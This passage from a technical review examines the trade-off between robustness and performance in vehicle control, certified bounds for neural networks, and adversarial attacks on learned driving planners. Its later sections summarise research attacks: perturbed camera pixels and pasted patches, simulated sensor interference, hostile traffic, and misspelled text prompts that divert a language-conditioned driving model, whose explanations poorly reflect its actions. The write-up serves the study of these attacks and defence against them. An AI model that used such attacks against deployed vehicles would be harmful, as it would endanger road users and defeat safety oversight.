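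In the lane example, $\gamma=1.81$ gives $P=1.8$, $M=4$ and $k=M/(1+M)=0.8$. Without the adversary, the next error would be $0.2x_t+w_t$. The worst push is 1.22 times that amount in the same direction, and its average energy is 1.86, almost twice that of the noise. The table shows the average cost of four controllers, each facing the adversary that harms it most:

| $k$ | Designed for | Noise only | Plus adversary, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Plus adversary, $\varepsilon=1.86$ |
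|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | Noise only | 1.62 | 2.95 | 11.1 |
| 0.685 | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 1.63 | 2.92 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | $\varepsilon=1.86$ | 1.71 | 3.00 | 10.1 |
| 1 | Worst case without noise | 2.00 | 3.46 | 11.2 |

An adversary with a tenth of the noise's energy raises the ordinary controller's cost by 82%, because it always pushes the error further in the direction it is already moving. The best possible design lowers the total cost by only about 1%. A design that assumes too strong an adversary can do worse than the ordinary controller, as $k=0.8$ does against the weak one. The pure worst-case design has the highest cost in every column, because the random noise is still present. The designer therefore needs a realistic estimate of $\varepsilon$, which the theory does not provide.

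### What makes robustness expensive

For systems with many state variables, Lee and colleagues put bounds on the extra average cost of the robust controller. Leaving out factors that depend on other properties of the system, they are

$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\ \lesssim\ \text{extra cost}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\nu$ measures controllability, meaning how strongly the control can move the state in the direction where it is weakest. The number $\eta$ measures how far disturbances build up under the ordinary controller. In one dimension it is $1/(1-(1-k)^2)$, or 1.2 for the controller with $k=0.618$. A barely stable loop that removes only 5% of the error per step has an $\eta$ of 10. Robustness therefore sacrifices little performance if the control acts well in every direction, but a lot if disturbances build up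 easily. The bounds hold only when $\gamma$ is large enough.

The first experiment used a system with a position and a speed, in which the control changes only the speed. The position changes by $\rho$ times the speed at each step, so the control has little influence on the position when $\rho$ is small. Over two steps, $\nu$ is 0.38 for $\rho=1$ and 0.04 for $\rho=0.3$. The gap between the ordinary and the robust controller widened as $\rho$ decreased, as the upper bound predicts.

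The second experiment compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. Under purely random noise, the controller designed for average noise was best, and the adversarially robust one came close. The robust controller was best when the mean of the noise drifted slowly, which resembles a changing wind. It was also necessarily best against the worst-case adversary, because Lee and colleagues had designed it for that adversary.

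*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to controllers that have to estimate the state. For these controllers, robustness also reduces performance more when the measurements reveal little about the state, and poor measurements and weak control amplify each other's effect. The upper bound on this performance loss follows the right trend, but in the paper's one-dimensional estimation example it exceeds the true loss by several orders of magnitude, so a designer cannot use it to set a margin.

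They also simulated a cart that balances a pole while a camera tracks one point on it. The lower the point, the less the camera reveals about the pole's angle. Although only random noise acted on the cart, the robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the LQG controller at all three heights tested, and its advantage grew as the point moved down. Both designs used a linear model, but the simulated pole was nonlinear. The 6% penalty in the lane example assumes a correct model. If the model is wrong, robustness can improve average performance too.

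### A car with little grip to spare

A car that already uses most of its grip has little control authority left for corrections. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the control in the lane example by a factor $b$, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t+w_t$. To keep the worst-case gain at 1.25, the controller must still remove 80% of the error at each step, which takes $k=0.8/b$:

| Control authority $b$ | Lowest average cost | Average cost at gain 1.25 | Increase |
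|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 3.71 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 5.52 | 17.7 | 221% |

Reducing the ordinary controller's gain by 23% would worsen performance by only 4 to 6% in all three cases. But the lane does not get wider when the car loses grip, so the same absolute limit on the gain still applies, and meeting it worsens performance much more. This suggests that a vehicle should keep some control authority in reserve, for example by slowing down before a bend.

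The linear model's error bound no longer holds once the tyres saturate, because the model assumes the controller can apply any force, while a real tyre has a maximum. Suppose the steering can move the car by at most 0.1 m per step and a steady wind pushes it by 0.15 m. The linear formula with $k=0.8$ predicts an error of at most 0.19 m, but the real error grows by 0.05 m at every step, whatever the value of $k$.

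A related problem is that the limit applies to average energy, so an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can save its energy for 100 steps and then push once with magnitude 3.2. A stable linear system recovers from any single push, but a car that has started to slide may not. Near the grip limit, the linear results therefore show only that the performance loss from robustness grows, not by how much. A tube with explicit acceleration limits, like the Munich race car's, accounts for the maximum force directly.

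### Training against a learned opponent

No such formula gives the best robust neural network. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed an approximate method that treats modelling errors as extra forces and trains a second network to apply them as harmfully as possible. For driving, the opponent usually controls other vehicles. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) writes the task as

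$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f}\ J(\pi,f),$$

where $J$ is the reward that the driving policy $\pi$ collects in traffic $f$. An inner loop looks for traffic that lowers the reward, and an outer loop improves the policy in that traffic.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a driver among rule-based vehicles, then trains adversarial vehicles against that driver, and finally trains a driver among the adversarial vehicles. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates many times between training the driver and training the adversary, so that the driver does not specialise in countering one fixed pattern of attack. Its test case is an unprotected left turn in simulation.

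Training a driving policy against a learned adversary does not certify its worst-case performance, because a longer search or a different kind of adversary may find something worse. The policy's reward against the trained adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case reward. In the linear-quadratic problem, by contrast, the formula gives an adversary that provably does the most harm possible for its energy.

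The search may also fail to converge. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that the objective is generally neither convex for one side nor concave for the other, which makes the joint optimisation fundamentally hard. The difficulty appears even in linear-quadratic problems. Zhang, Hu and Başar used these as a test case in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that the popular scheme of greedily alternating the two sides' updates can easily destabilise the system.

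The lane example shows one way this can happen. At $\gamma=1.81$ a solution exists at $k=0.8$, but suppose training starts from the ordinary controller with $k=0.618$. An opponent that pushes by 0.618 times the error cancels the correction exactly, so the error never shrinks. At each step, every unit of squared error adds $3.27\times0.382=1.25$ to the opponent's penalty and 1.38 to the car's cost. The opponent gains from pushing forever, so its best reply has no limit, and the driver has to learn from runs in which the car leaves the road.

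Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) state in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to train than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can even leave the controller less robust than before.

### Attacks that a driver can survive

In traffic, an opponent can also create situations that no driver could escape, for example by steering a car in the next lane straight into the learner's side. The learner receives the same large penalty whatever it does. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such scenes provide no useful learning signal and push the policy towards excessive caution. They therefore allow only attacks that at least one policy could survive.

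Nobody can test every possible policy on a scene, so Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to judge whether the scene is solvable. They train the traffic generator towards dangerous scenes that the expert can handle. The share of unsolvable scenes fell from about 4% to 0.1%, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 s. A second network predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene, and training concentrates on scenes where that chance is low.

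They trained policies in simulation on 382 scenes reconstructed from recorded traffic and tested them on 98 others, with and without adversarial vehicles:

| Training | Crashes, normal scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes | Route completed, normal scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
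| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

Here adversarial training also reduced crashes in normal scenes, so the table shows no trade-off. This doesn't contradict the linear-quadratic results, which compare controllers that are already optimal for their task. A policy that crashes in almost a fifth of normal scenes is far from optimal, so adversarial training can improve it in both normal and adversarial scenes. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, the normal crash rates in the second and third rows differ by 1.2 percentage points, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.6 points.

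The best policy still crashed in almost a third of the adversarial scenes. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable for the policy, because the expert used to judge whether a scene is solvable is given the exact future positions of all other vehicles. A real car can only react to what it sees, so it may be unable to avoid a crash that the expert avoids by braking before the danger is visible.

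## Certifying a network's decisions under false observations

The adversaries in those training runs changed how other vehicles drove. An adversary can instead change what the car observes, for example by making a pedestrian appear half a metre from where they really are. If the designer can bound that shift, they can calculate how much it could harm a network's decision.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) describe CARRL, an early method of this kind, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It leaves the trained network unchanged and changes only how the robot uses its output. The network is a deep Q-network, which takes the observed state $s$ and estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each possible action $a$. This value is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Normally the robot takes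 the action with the highest value.

### Linear bounds, layer by layer

When an observation may be false, the relevant measure of an action is its lowest value across all the states the robot might really be in. Finding this minimum exactly is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for most robots to do while driving. CARRL instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum.

Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$. Suppose the program knows that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If both are positive, the output is $z$, and if both are negative, it is 0. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the neuron is undecided, and the program encloses its output between two parallel lines:

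$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

As an example, take a network with two hidden neurons that decides whether a robot goes straight or swerves. Its only input is a pedestrian's sideways distance $x$ from the robot's path, in metres:

$$h_1=\max(0,x-0.5),\quad h_2=\max(0,x-1.5),\quad Q(\text{straight})=h_1-h_2,\quad Q(\text{swerve})=0.6.$$

The value of going straight rises from 0 at a distance of 0.5 m to 1 at 1.5 m. If the sensor reports 1.3 m, the value is 0.8 and the robot goes straight.

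Now suppose the reported distance may be wrong by 0.4 m, so the true distance is between 0.9 and 1.7 m. The sum in the first neuron is then always positive, and $h_1=x-0.5$. The sum in the second lies between −0.6 and 0.2, so that neuron is undecided. The slope of its lines is $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and the upper line is $0.25(x-0.9)$. Since the network subtracts $h_2$, the upper line gives the lower bound on the value:

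$$Q(\text{straight})\ \ge\ (x-0.5)-0.25(x-0.9)=0.75x-0.275.$$

At 0.9 m this is 0.40, which is less than the 0.6 for swerving. A robot that wants the best worst case therefore swerves.

In a deeper network, the program uses the lines from one layer to find the ranges of the sums in the next, draws new lines there, and continues to the output. Each action's value then has a lower bound that is linear in the original inputs, with a coefficient $A_i$ for input $i$ and a constant $\Gamma$. If the observed inputs are $\hat s_i$ and each may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_i$, the lowest possible value is at least

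$$\Gamma+\sum_i A_i\hat s_i-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|A_i|.$$

For the example, this gives $-0.275+0.975-0.30=0.40$ again. Because every input has its own $\varepsilon_i$, the designer can allow for errors in a pedestrian's position without also assuming errors in the robot's goal.

The bounds loosen as the assumed error grows, because more neurons are undecided and the lines lie further apart. In the example, an error of up to 1 m leaves both neurons undecided and gives a lower bound of −0.18 for going straight, although this network never outputs less than 0.

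### The action with the best worst case

The ideal decision rule is the max-min problem of robust optimisation, applied to what the robot observes:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \min_{|s_i-\hat s_i|\le\varepsilon_i} Q(s,a).$$

CARRL replaces the inner minimum with its lower bound. Everett and colleagues tested it in a simulation where a robot moving at 1 m/s had to pass another moving agent. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and chose among 11 heading changes of up to 30 degrees to either side. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. An attacker shifted the other agent's observed position by up to 0.23 m in each coordinate, in the direction that most favoured the worst action.

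Collisions increased sharply with the size of the attack when the robot had no protection. With CARRL, they decreased as the assumed shift grew. The average reward improved up to an assumed shift of about 0.1 m and dropped steeply above about 0.2 m. At 2 m, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The best assumed shift increased with the attacker's actual shift, which a designer would not normally know. A larger assumed shift also reduced collisions with agents that deliberately drove at the robot, although the certificate does not cover that behaviour.

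In an earlier account, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lütjens, Everett and How attribute the drop partly to training. A large box around the observed position contains situations that the network rarely saw in training, where its values are unreliable. They add that even a perfect network might stop or run away when every action could end in a collision. The worst-case planner of Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty.

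Loose bounds matter less for small shifts. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower linear program that gives tighter bounds. For assumed shifts below 0.1 m, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time. For a large shift, the lower bound on one action's value was 0.16, while the lowest value they found by sampling was 0.30.

They also tried camera-like input with the video game Pong, where the attacker moved the ball by up to seven pixels. Linear bounds were unnecessary here because the program could move the ball back by every possible distance and run the network on each resulting image, at most eight in all. It then chose the action with the best worst case. This method is exact, but only because the attack has one known form. If an attacker could alter each of the input's 28,224 pixel values separately, there would be far too many images to try.

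### What the certificate covers

For each decision, CARRL also calculates a limit on how much value the robot can lose by not knowing the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. In the two-neuron example with an error of 0.4 m, the upper bound for going straight is 1.15 and the lower bound for swerving is 0.60, so the certified limit is $1.15-0.60=0.55$. The largest actual loss is 0.40, which occurs when the pedestrian is at least 1.5 m away and the robot swerves unnecessarily.

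This certificate depends on the bound on the observation error. For a sensor with normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a bound of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. If a robot makes ten independent measurements a second, the error would exceed this bound about once every two seconds.

The proof also assumes the network's values are correct. Everett and colleagues consider the case in which every value may be wrong by up to $\alpha$. The robot would still choose the same action, but the limit on its loss would grow by $2\alpha$. No one knows $\alpha$ for a real network, and it is probably largest in unfamiliar situations.

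Even a correct value does not determine the probability of a collision. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, a value of 0.4 could mean a 52% chance of reaching the goal and a 48% chance of a collision, or a 40% chance of reaching the goal and no risk of collision. A designer who wants to certify safety needs a network whose output measures safety alone, like the value function on the Stanford car.

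The certificate applies to one decision, and the values behind it assume that the robot observes the world correctly from the next step on. An attacker who shifts every observation can therefore push the robot slightly off course each time. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers the network and the vehicle together over the whole drive.

### Why errors accumulate in a closed loop

Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible states. A program computes every command the network might give in those states, applies the commands to a model of the vehicle to obtain the set of states one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the drive is safe for every starting state in the original set.

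The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The result remains a valid proof, but the extra space in each shape is carried into the next step. For the car that halves its distance from the lane centre at every step, an error between −1 and 1 m leads to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m. A program that stores only these two ranges does not record that the correction always opposes the error, so it adds the ranges and calculates that the next error may be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 m. After ten steps it allows for an error of 58 m, while the real one is at most 1 mm.

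The box's shape adds further error, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the possible states form a square that the vehicle's motion turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. A box with sides parallel to the axes needs twice the area to enclose the turned square, and the next step starts from this larger box. After ten steps the area is 1,024 times too large.

### Perception error as the opponent

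Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the wrapping effect by storing a value function on a grid, as the Stanford team did for two cars. At Stanford, the car chose its best move with full knowledge of the state. Here the controller $\pi$ is fixed and acts on a false state $x+e$, so only the opponent, who picks the perception error $e$, still has a choice:

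$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \min_{e} V_k(x')\Bigr\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ when the vehicle executes the command $\pi(x+e)$. As before, $\ell$ is the distance to the unsafe region.

Lin and colleagues first consider an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a formula with two gains converts these estimates into a turning rate. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and bounded them with a box, without analysing the network itself. With three state variables and about a million grid cells, verifying 20 s of taxiing took at most 2 s on a graphics processor. The aircraft was provably safe for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors.

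At 99.7% coverage, the original gains no longer passed, but other gains found by the calculation did. The calculation also showed why some controllers fail. If the gain on sideways position is too high, the aircraft overcorrects for a false offset and leaves the runway. If the gain on heading is too high, the aircraft drifts off course while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

The guarantee does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. If these errors occurred as often as in the test set and the aircraft used ten images a second, there would be one about every 31 s. The test images also provide little evidence of how often they would occur in other weather or at other runways.

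In the second case, a rover drives among obstacles at 1 m/s, and its position error grows by 0.1 m in each direction for every second that its headlights are off. One of its controllers is a network trained to imitate MPC. Lin and colleagues used bound propagation to find the range of commands the network could give for every possible false state, and let the opponent choose any command in that range. The grid had 100 points in each of the three state variables and in time. The bounds took about 30 minutes to compute for a horizon of 5 s, and the value function another 20 s. From the result, they worked out how long the rover could safely drive before it had to switch its headlights back on.

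They also simulated 10,000 drives from each grid point, using the original MPC controller and random errors, but this test missed many of the unsafe states. Random errors probably tend to cancel out, whereas the worst errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

A smaller test measured the wrapping effect directly. The rover had one obstacle to avoid, and its network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Lin and colleagues computed the set of unsafe starting states with their own method and with NNV 2.0, a common tool that propagates sets:

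| Horizon | Unsafe set, grid method | Unsafe set, NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

The volumes are in m²·rad. The grid method took about 27 s on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. A more precise setting of NNV reduced the ratio at 1 s from 2.38 to 2.04 but could not run much past 1 s, because the number of sets grew exponentially. However, the grid method is practical only for systems with few states, as the Stanford table showed.

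### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses no grid and combines forward and backward calculations, so that each covers fewer steps. For a drive of 50 steps, the program computes where the vehicle could be after 47 steps. It then works backwards from the obstacle to find every state from which the vehicle could hit it within the last three. If these two sets do not overlap, and the vehicle cannot hit the obstacle in the first 47 steps, the drive is safe. To prove that the vehicle reaches its goal, the program checks that the set of possible states after 47 steps lies inside a set of states from which arrival is certain.

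Within the forward part, the program handles up to ten steps in a single optimisation problem. This preserves the link between each state and the command that follows from it, but the problem grows with every step it includes. The table gives the results for the largest network in each test. The combined time is the sum of the separate proofs that the system avoids the unsafe region and reaches its goal, which the forward method proves in one run:

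| System | States | Hidden layers | Horizon | Forward only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 × 200 neurons | 2 s | 3 s | 26 s |
| Car | 4 | 1 × 1,000 neurons | 10 s | 49 min | 13 min |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 × 128 neurons | 1 s | 2.0 h | 4.1 h |

The combination saves time for the car but not for the cart, where the backward analysis takes more time than it saves. For the aircraft, it speeds up the proof of avoidance by a factor of 1.7 but slows down the proof of arrival.

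These proofs cover very few situations. The car starts in a square 0.05 units wide (5 cm if the unit is a metre), its heading is known to within 0.01 rad, and its controller receives the exact state. The only disturbance is a tiny error in acceleration. A proof for an ordinary parking space would have to start from a much larger set or combine thousands of small ones, and false observations would widen every set further.

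### Splitting the undecided neurons

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into cases. In the two-neuron example with an error of up to 1 m, the lower bound for going straight was −0.18. Suppose the program considers distances below and above 0.5 m separately. Below 0.5 m, both neurons output 0, so the value is exactly 0. Above 0.5 m, the first neuron is no longer undecided, and the lower bound is also 0. One split therefore raises the overall lower bound from −0.18 to 0, which is the true minimum.

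Verifiers that check a network on its own already use this method on graphics processors. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends it to the closed loop of network and vehicle. Its verifier chains together a copy of the network and a copy of the vehicle model for every time step, and encloses the curved functions in the vehicle model between linear bounds, as CARRL does with undecided neurons. It can then carry bounds through the whole drive while keeping track of how each command depends on the state. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits an undecided neuron or divides the range of a state variable, and it stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

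The number of cases can double with each split, so 20 splits may produce a million. For the car with 1,000 neurons and 50 time steps, the chain contains 50,000 neuron copies, so the program has to choose its splits well. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report a significant improvement over earlier solvers. They say those solvers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

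### The distance to a driving planner

The camera-based model from KE:SAI has 68 million parameters, which is small for a current end-to-end planner. The largest network in the FABRIC tests, the one for the cart, has about 82,000, and the car's has about 7,000. The inputs differ even more in size, since the verified networks receive a few numbers, while a colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000.

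Certifying one decision at a time would scale better, because bound propagation time grows roughly in proportion to network size. In the collision-avoidance test, a decision took 1.85 ms with the bounds and 0.30 ms without them. If the same ratio applied to DrivoR, its time would rise from 110 ms to almost 0.7 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 20 m. Faster hardware could solve that problem, but the bounds would probably be too loose to use, because they loosen with each layer.

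A larger obstacle is that DrivoR has no list of objects whose positions a designer could bound. Bounding the pixels instead does not help much, because a small change allowed in every pixel does not correspond to any particular shift of a pedestrian. A closed-loop proof would also need a model that gives the possible images for every position of the car, which Lin and colleagues leave for future work. Their taxiing example avoids the need for such a model by separating perception from control and bounding the errors in what passes between them. An end-to-end planner would have to be partly split in the same way, for instance by passing a short list of objects and positions to a small network that makes the final choice.

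The proofs also take too long to repeat for every new situation. Verifying 10 s of driving took 13 minutes for one starting area and one fixed obstacle, whereas the check on the BMW had about 20 ms to examine a new scene. Developers would therefore have to verify the closed loop before the drive, for all the road layouts and traffic the car might meet, and again whenever they retrained the network.

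In the near term, these methods are better suited to the components that supervise a learned planner. The linear controller that takes over at the end of the Zurich filter's plan is about as simple as the one on the taxiing aircraft, so the method of Lin and colleagues could probably show how large a position error the controller tolerates. The learned driver could then be any size, as long as the error in the filter's position input stays within that bound.

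## What attacks on learned driving planners show

Bound propagation can certify a small network's decision against observation errors up to a stated size. It does not yet scale to full-size driving planners, so researchers attack those planners and measure the effects. Three of four recent studies alter the planner's inputs, while the fourth instead makes another vehicle drive dangerously. None of the four used a real vehicle.

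### Small changes to a camera image

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score candidate trajectories, as DrivoR does. Their attack, DERAIL, is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the planner's weights. The attacker may change every pixel value in the front camera's image by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 3%, a difference people can hardly see.

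In a separate test, Bouzidi and colleagues pasted a patch of coloured texture onto a nearby vehicle in the image. They call this attack physical, but they did not print a patch or film one from a moving car. The table gives the share of NAVSIM scenes with an at-fault collision, before and after each attack:

| Planner | Candidates | Altered pixels | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
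| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The patch does less harm partly because one patch has to work in many scenes, whereas the altered pixels were different for each scene. The altered pixels also made planners leave the road more often. GTRS-DP did so in 60% of scenes, compared with 3.5% without the attack. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, limiting the brightness change to 2 levels, a quarter of the earlier limit, still raised the collision rate from 11% to 30%.

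Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a successful attack, and on that basis report a 100% success rate against all four planners. A patch of random texture also succeeded every time against GTRS-Aug on one recorded drive, although it caused no additional collisions. The collision rates are more informative, but NAVSIM grades a single planned trajectory against a recorded scene, so they don't show whether the planner would recover when it plans again.

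The attack also depends heavily on knowledge of the planner's internals. Alterations computed for one family of planners had almost no effect on another family, and only a small effect on other planners in the same family. This gives some protection against an outsider, but less against someone who obtains the software from one car, because a whole fleet usually runs the same version.

### Misspelled instructions

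NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 receive camera images and a short text prompt, write a brief explanation of what they are about to do, and output a trajectory. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupts only the text, using misspellings, scrambled words and odd capitals that preserve its meaning. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Speech recognition in a car could introduce similar errors without any attacker.

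In closed-loop simulation, the models drove through 50 clips with a new random corruption at every step. The attack succeeded in 72% of clips against Alpamayo 1 and 48% against Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if, for at least four consecutive steps, the car was over 0.5 m further from the reference path than in a run with clean text. With a threshold of 3 m, the rates fall to 32% and 20%. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four additional collisions. The simulator is partly random, so two runs with clean text may also drift apart. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the 72% is due to chance.

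Both models largely ignored correctly spelled malicious instructions, but misspelling a harmless prompt was enough to change the car's trajectory. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the models' explanations and changes in the trajectory, so a supervisor who reads the explanations would miss many dangerous plans.

### Blur, stripes and ghost objects

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates three kinds of interference with a car's cameras: blur like that which sound waves can cause in an image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals, and faint digital patterns that make object detectors report objects that aren't there. The attacker has no access to the planner. The tests ran in the CARLA driving simulator, on one 1,130 m route with dense traffic.

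The two planners, Transfuser and Interfuser, combine cameras with a laser scanner, which the attacks did not touch. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 36. Blur did the most damage:

| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
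|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Blurring fewer than two of the cameras' 20 images per second was enough to reduce Transfuser's score by almost two thirds. The other results are less consistent. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in several runs with stripes in the images. On a single route, a small change in timing can determine whether the car meets a pedestrian, so individual scores are weak evidence of an attack's effect.

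Putting the strongest stripes in every image stopped Transfuser after 3 m. It committed no infraction, but stopping the car would be enough for an attacker who wants to block a road.

### Hostile driving with intact sensors

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested the planners UniAD and VAD against another vehicle that tries to cause a collision. That vehicle can cut in, brake suddenly or merge too early, but it follows one of 32 trajectories that a model trained on real traffic predicts as possible. The attack does not involve tampering with the cameras. UniAD completed 87% of more than 500 recorded traffic segments in ordinary traffic and 40% with the hostile vehicle, while VAD completed 81% and 41%. Both stayed on the road about as well as in ordinary traffic, so collisions account for most of the difference.

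Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, and Geng and colleagues do not report how many a good driver could have prevented. The simulation also puts the planners at a disadvantage, because they plan only twice a second and receive artificial camera images, on which UniAD detects objects only about half as accurately as on real ones. Both limitations also apply in ordinary simulated traffic, but they matter more when another car suddenly cuts in.

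### Adversaries inside the set

A worst-case guarantee holds against a deliberate adversary as well as against chance, provided the adversary's actions stay inside the uncertainty set. The Stanford car's guarantee is calculated for another driver who is trying to hit it. Its uncertainty set would include the hostile vehicle in Geng and colleagues' tests, because that vehicle obeys the laws of physics. The BMW check is calculated for lawful behaviour, so its set would include the hostile vehicle's emergency braking but not an illegal cut-in.

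Conversely, an error can fall outside the designer's set without any adversary. The misspellings in the Alpamayo tests, for example, were random. The cause of the error doesn't matter, only whether the set contains it.

### The step of the proof that fails

Take again the car that approaches a stationary queue on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s². Its cameras report a distance $\hat s$ to the queue, and the true distance is $s$. The designer has proved that the car always stops in time if the reported distance is wrong by at most 0.3 m. The proof has three steps:

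$$\begin{aligned}&\text{1. Perception:} && s\ge\hat s-0.3\\ &\text{2. Planner:} && v^2/8\le\hat s-0.3\\ &\text{3. Conclusion:} && v^2/8\le s\end{aligned}$$

Now an attack makes the queue appear 3 m further away than it is. The car is driving at 20 m/s, the reported distance is 50.3 m and the true distance is 47.3 m. Step 2 still holds, because the stopping distance of $20^2/8=50$ m is less than the reported distance. The car brakes at 4 m/s² as planned and hits the queue at 4.6 m/s (17 km/h).

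The proof fails at step 1, an unchecked assumption about perception. The planner works as designed, and its constraint holds until the impact. A safety filter with the same input would not intervene, even on a dry road where the car could brake twice as hard.

Widening the bound to 3 m would repair this proof and slow the car only slightly. At a reported distance of 50.3 m, the car would have to drive at 19.5 m/s instead of 20 m/s. But a planner that allowed for a 3 m sideways error could never overtake, because two cars 2 m wide, each centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, pass each other with a gap of 1.5 m.

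### How attacks leave the set

Designers usually take the bound on perception errors from test data. *VISION-SLS* (2026), for example, calibrates its bound on recorded data and offers hard safety guarantees if the bound is valid. On a simulated small-scale car, it kept every run safe, compared with 93% for an earlier method. But test data show how often large errors occur among ordinary images, and an attacker looks for the rare image that produces one. In DiffusionDrive's tests, a patch of random texture raised the collision rate from 1.3% to 2.2%, while a DERAIL patch of the same size raised it to 13.6%. Conformal prediction also fails against attacks, because an image chosen by an attacker is not exchangeable with the calibration images.

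The uncertainty set is also in metres, whereas the attack acts on pixels, and no fixed exchange rate exists between them. Imagine a perception network so simple that it computes the distance as a weighted sum of pixel values. A colour image of 900 by 1,600 pixels, the size that Bouzidi and colleagues used, has 4.32 million values. Suppose that taking any one of them from its minimum to its maximum changes the estimate by 0.022 mm. If every value changes by 8 levels up or down at random, the changes almost cancel out and typically shift the estimate by 1.4 mm. If they all push the estimate in the same direction, they shift it by

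$$\frac{8}{255}\times 4{,}320{,}000\times 0.022\ \text{mm}\approx 3\ \text{m}.$$

A designer who tested this network with random noise would consider a 0.3 m bound very generous. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Bouzidi and colleagues report that changes of 8 levels moved planned trajectories by 2 to 5 m.

A planner typically has one distance constraint for each detected object, so an attack that hides a cyclist removes a constraint, and no margin around the remaining objects can replace it. Ghost objects add false constraints, which may leave the planner without any valid plan. Sahu and colleagues tested ghost objects but not the removal of real ones, which would probably be more dangerous.

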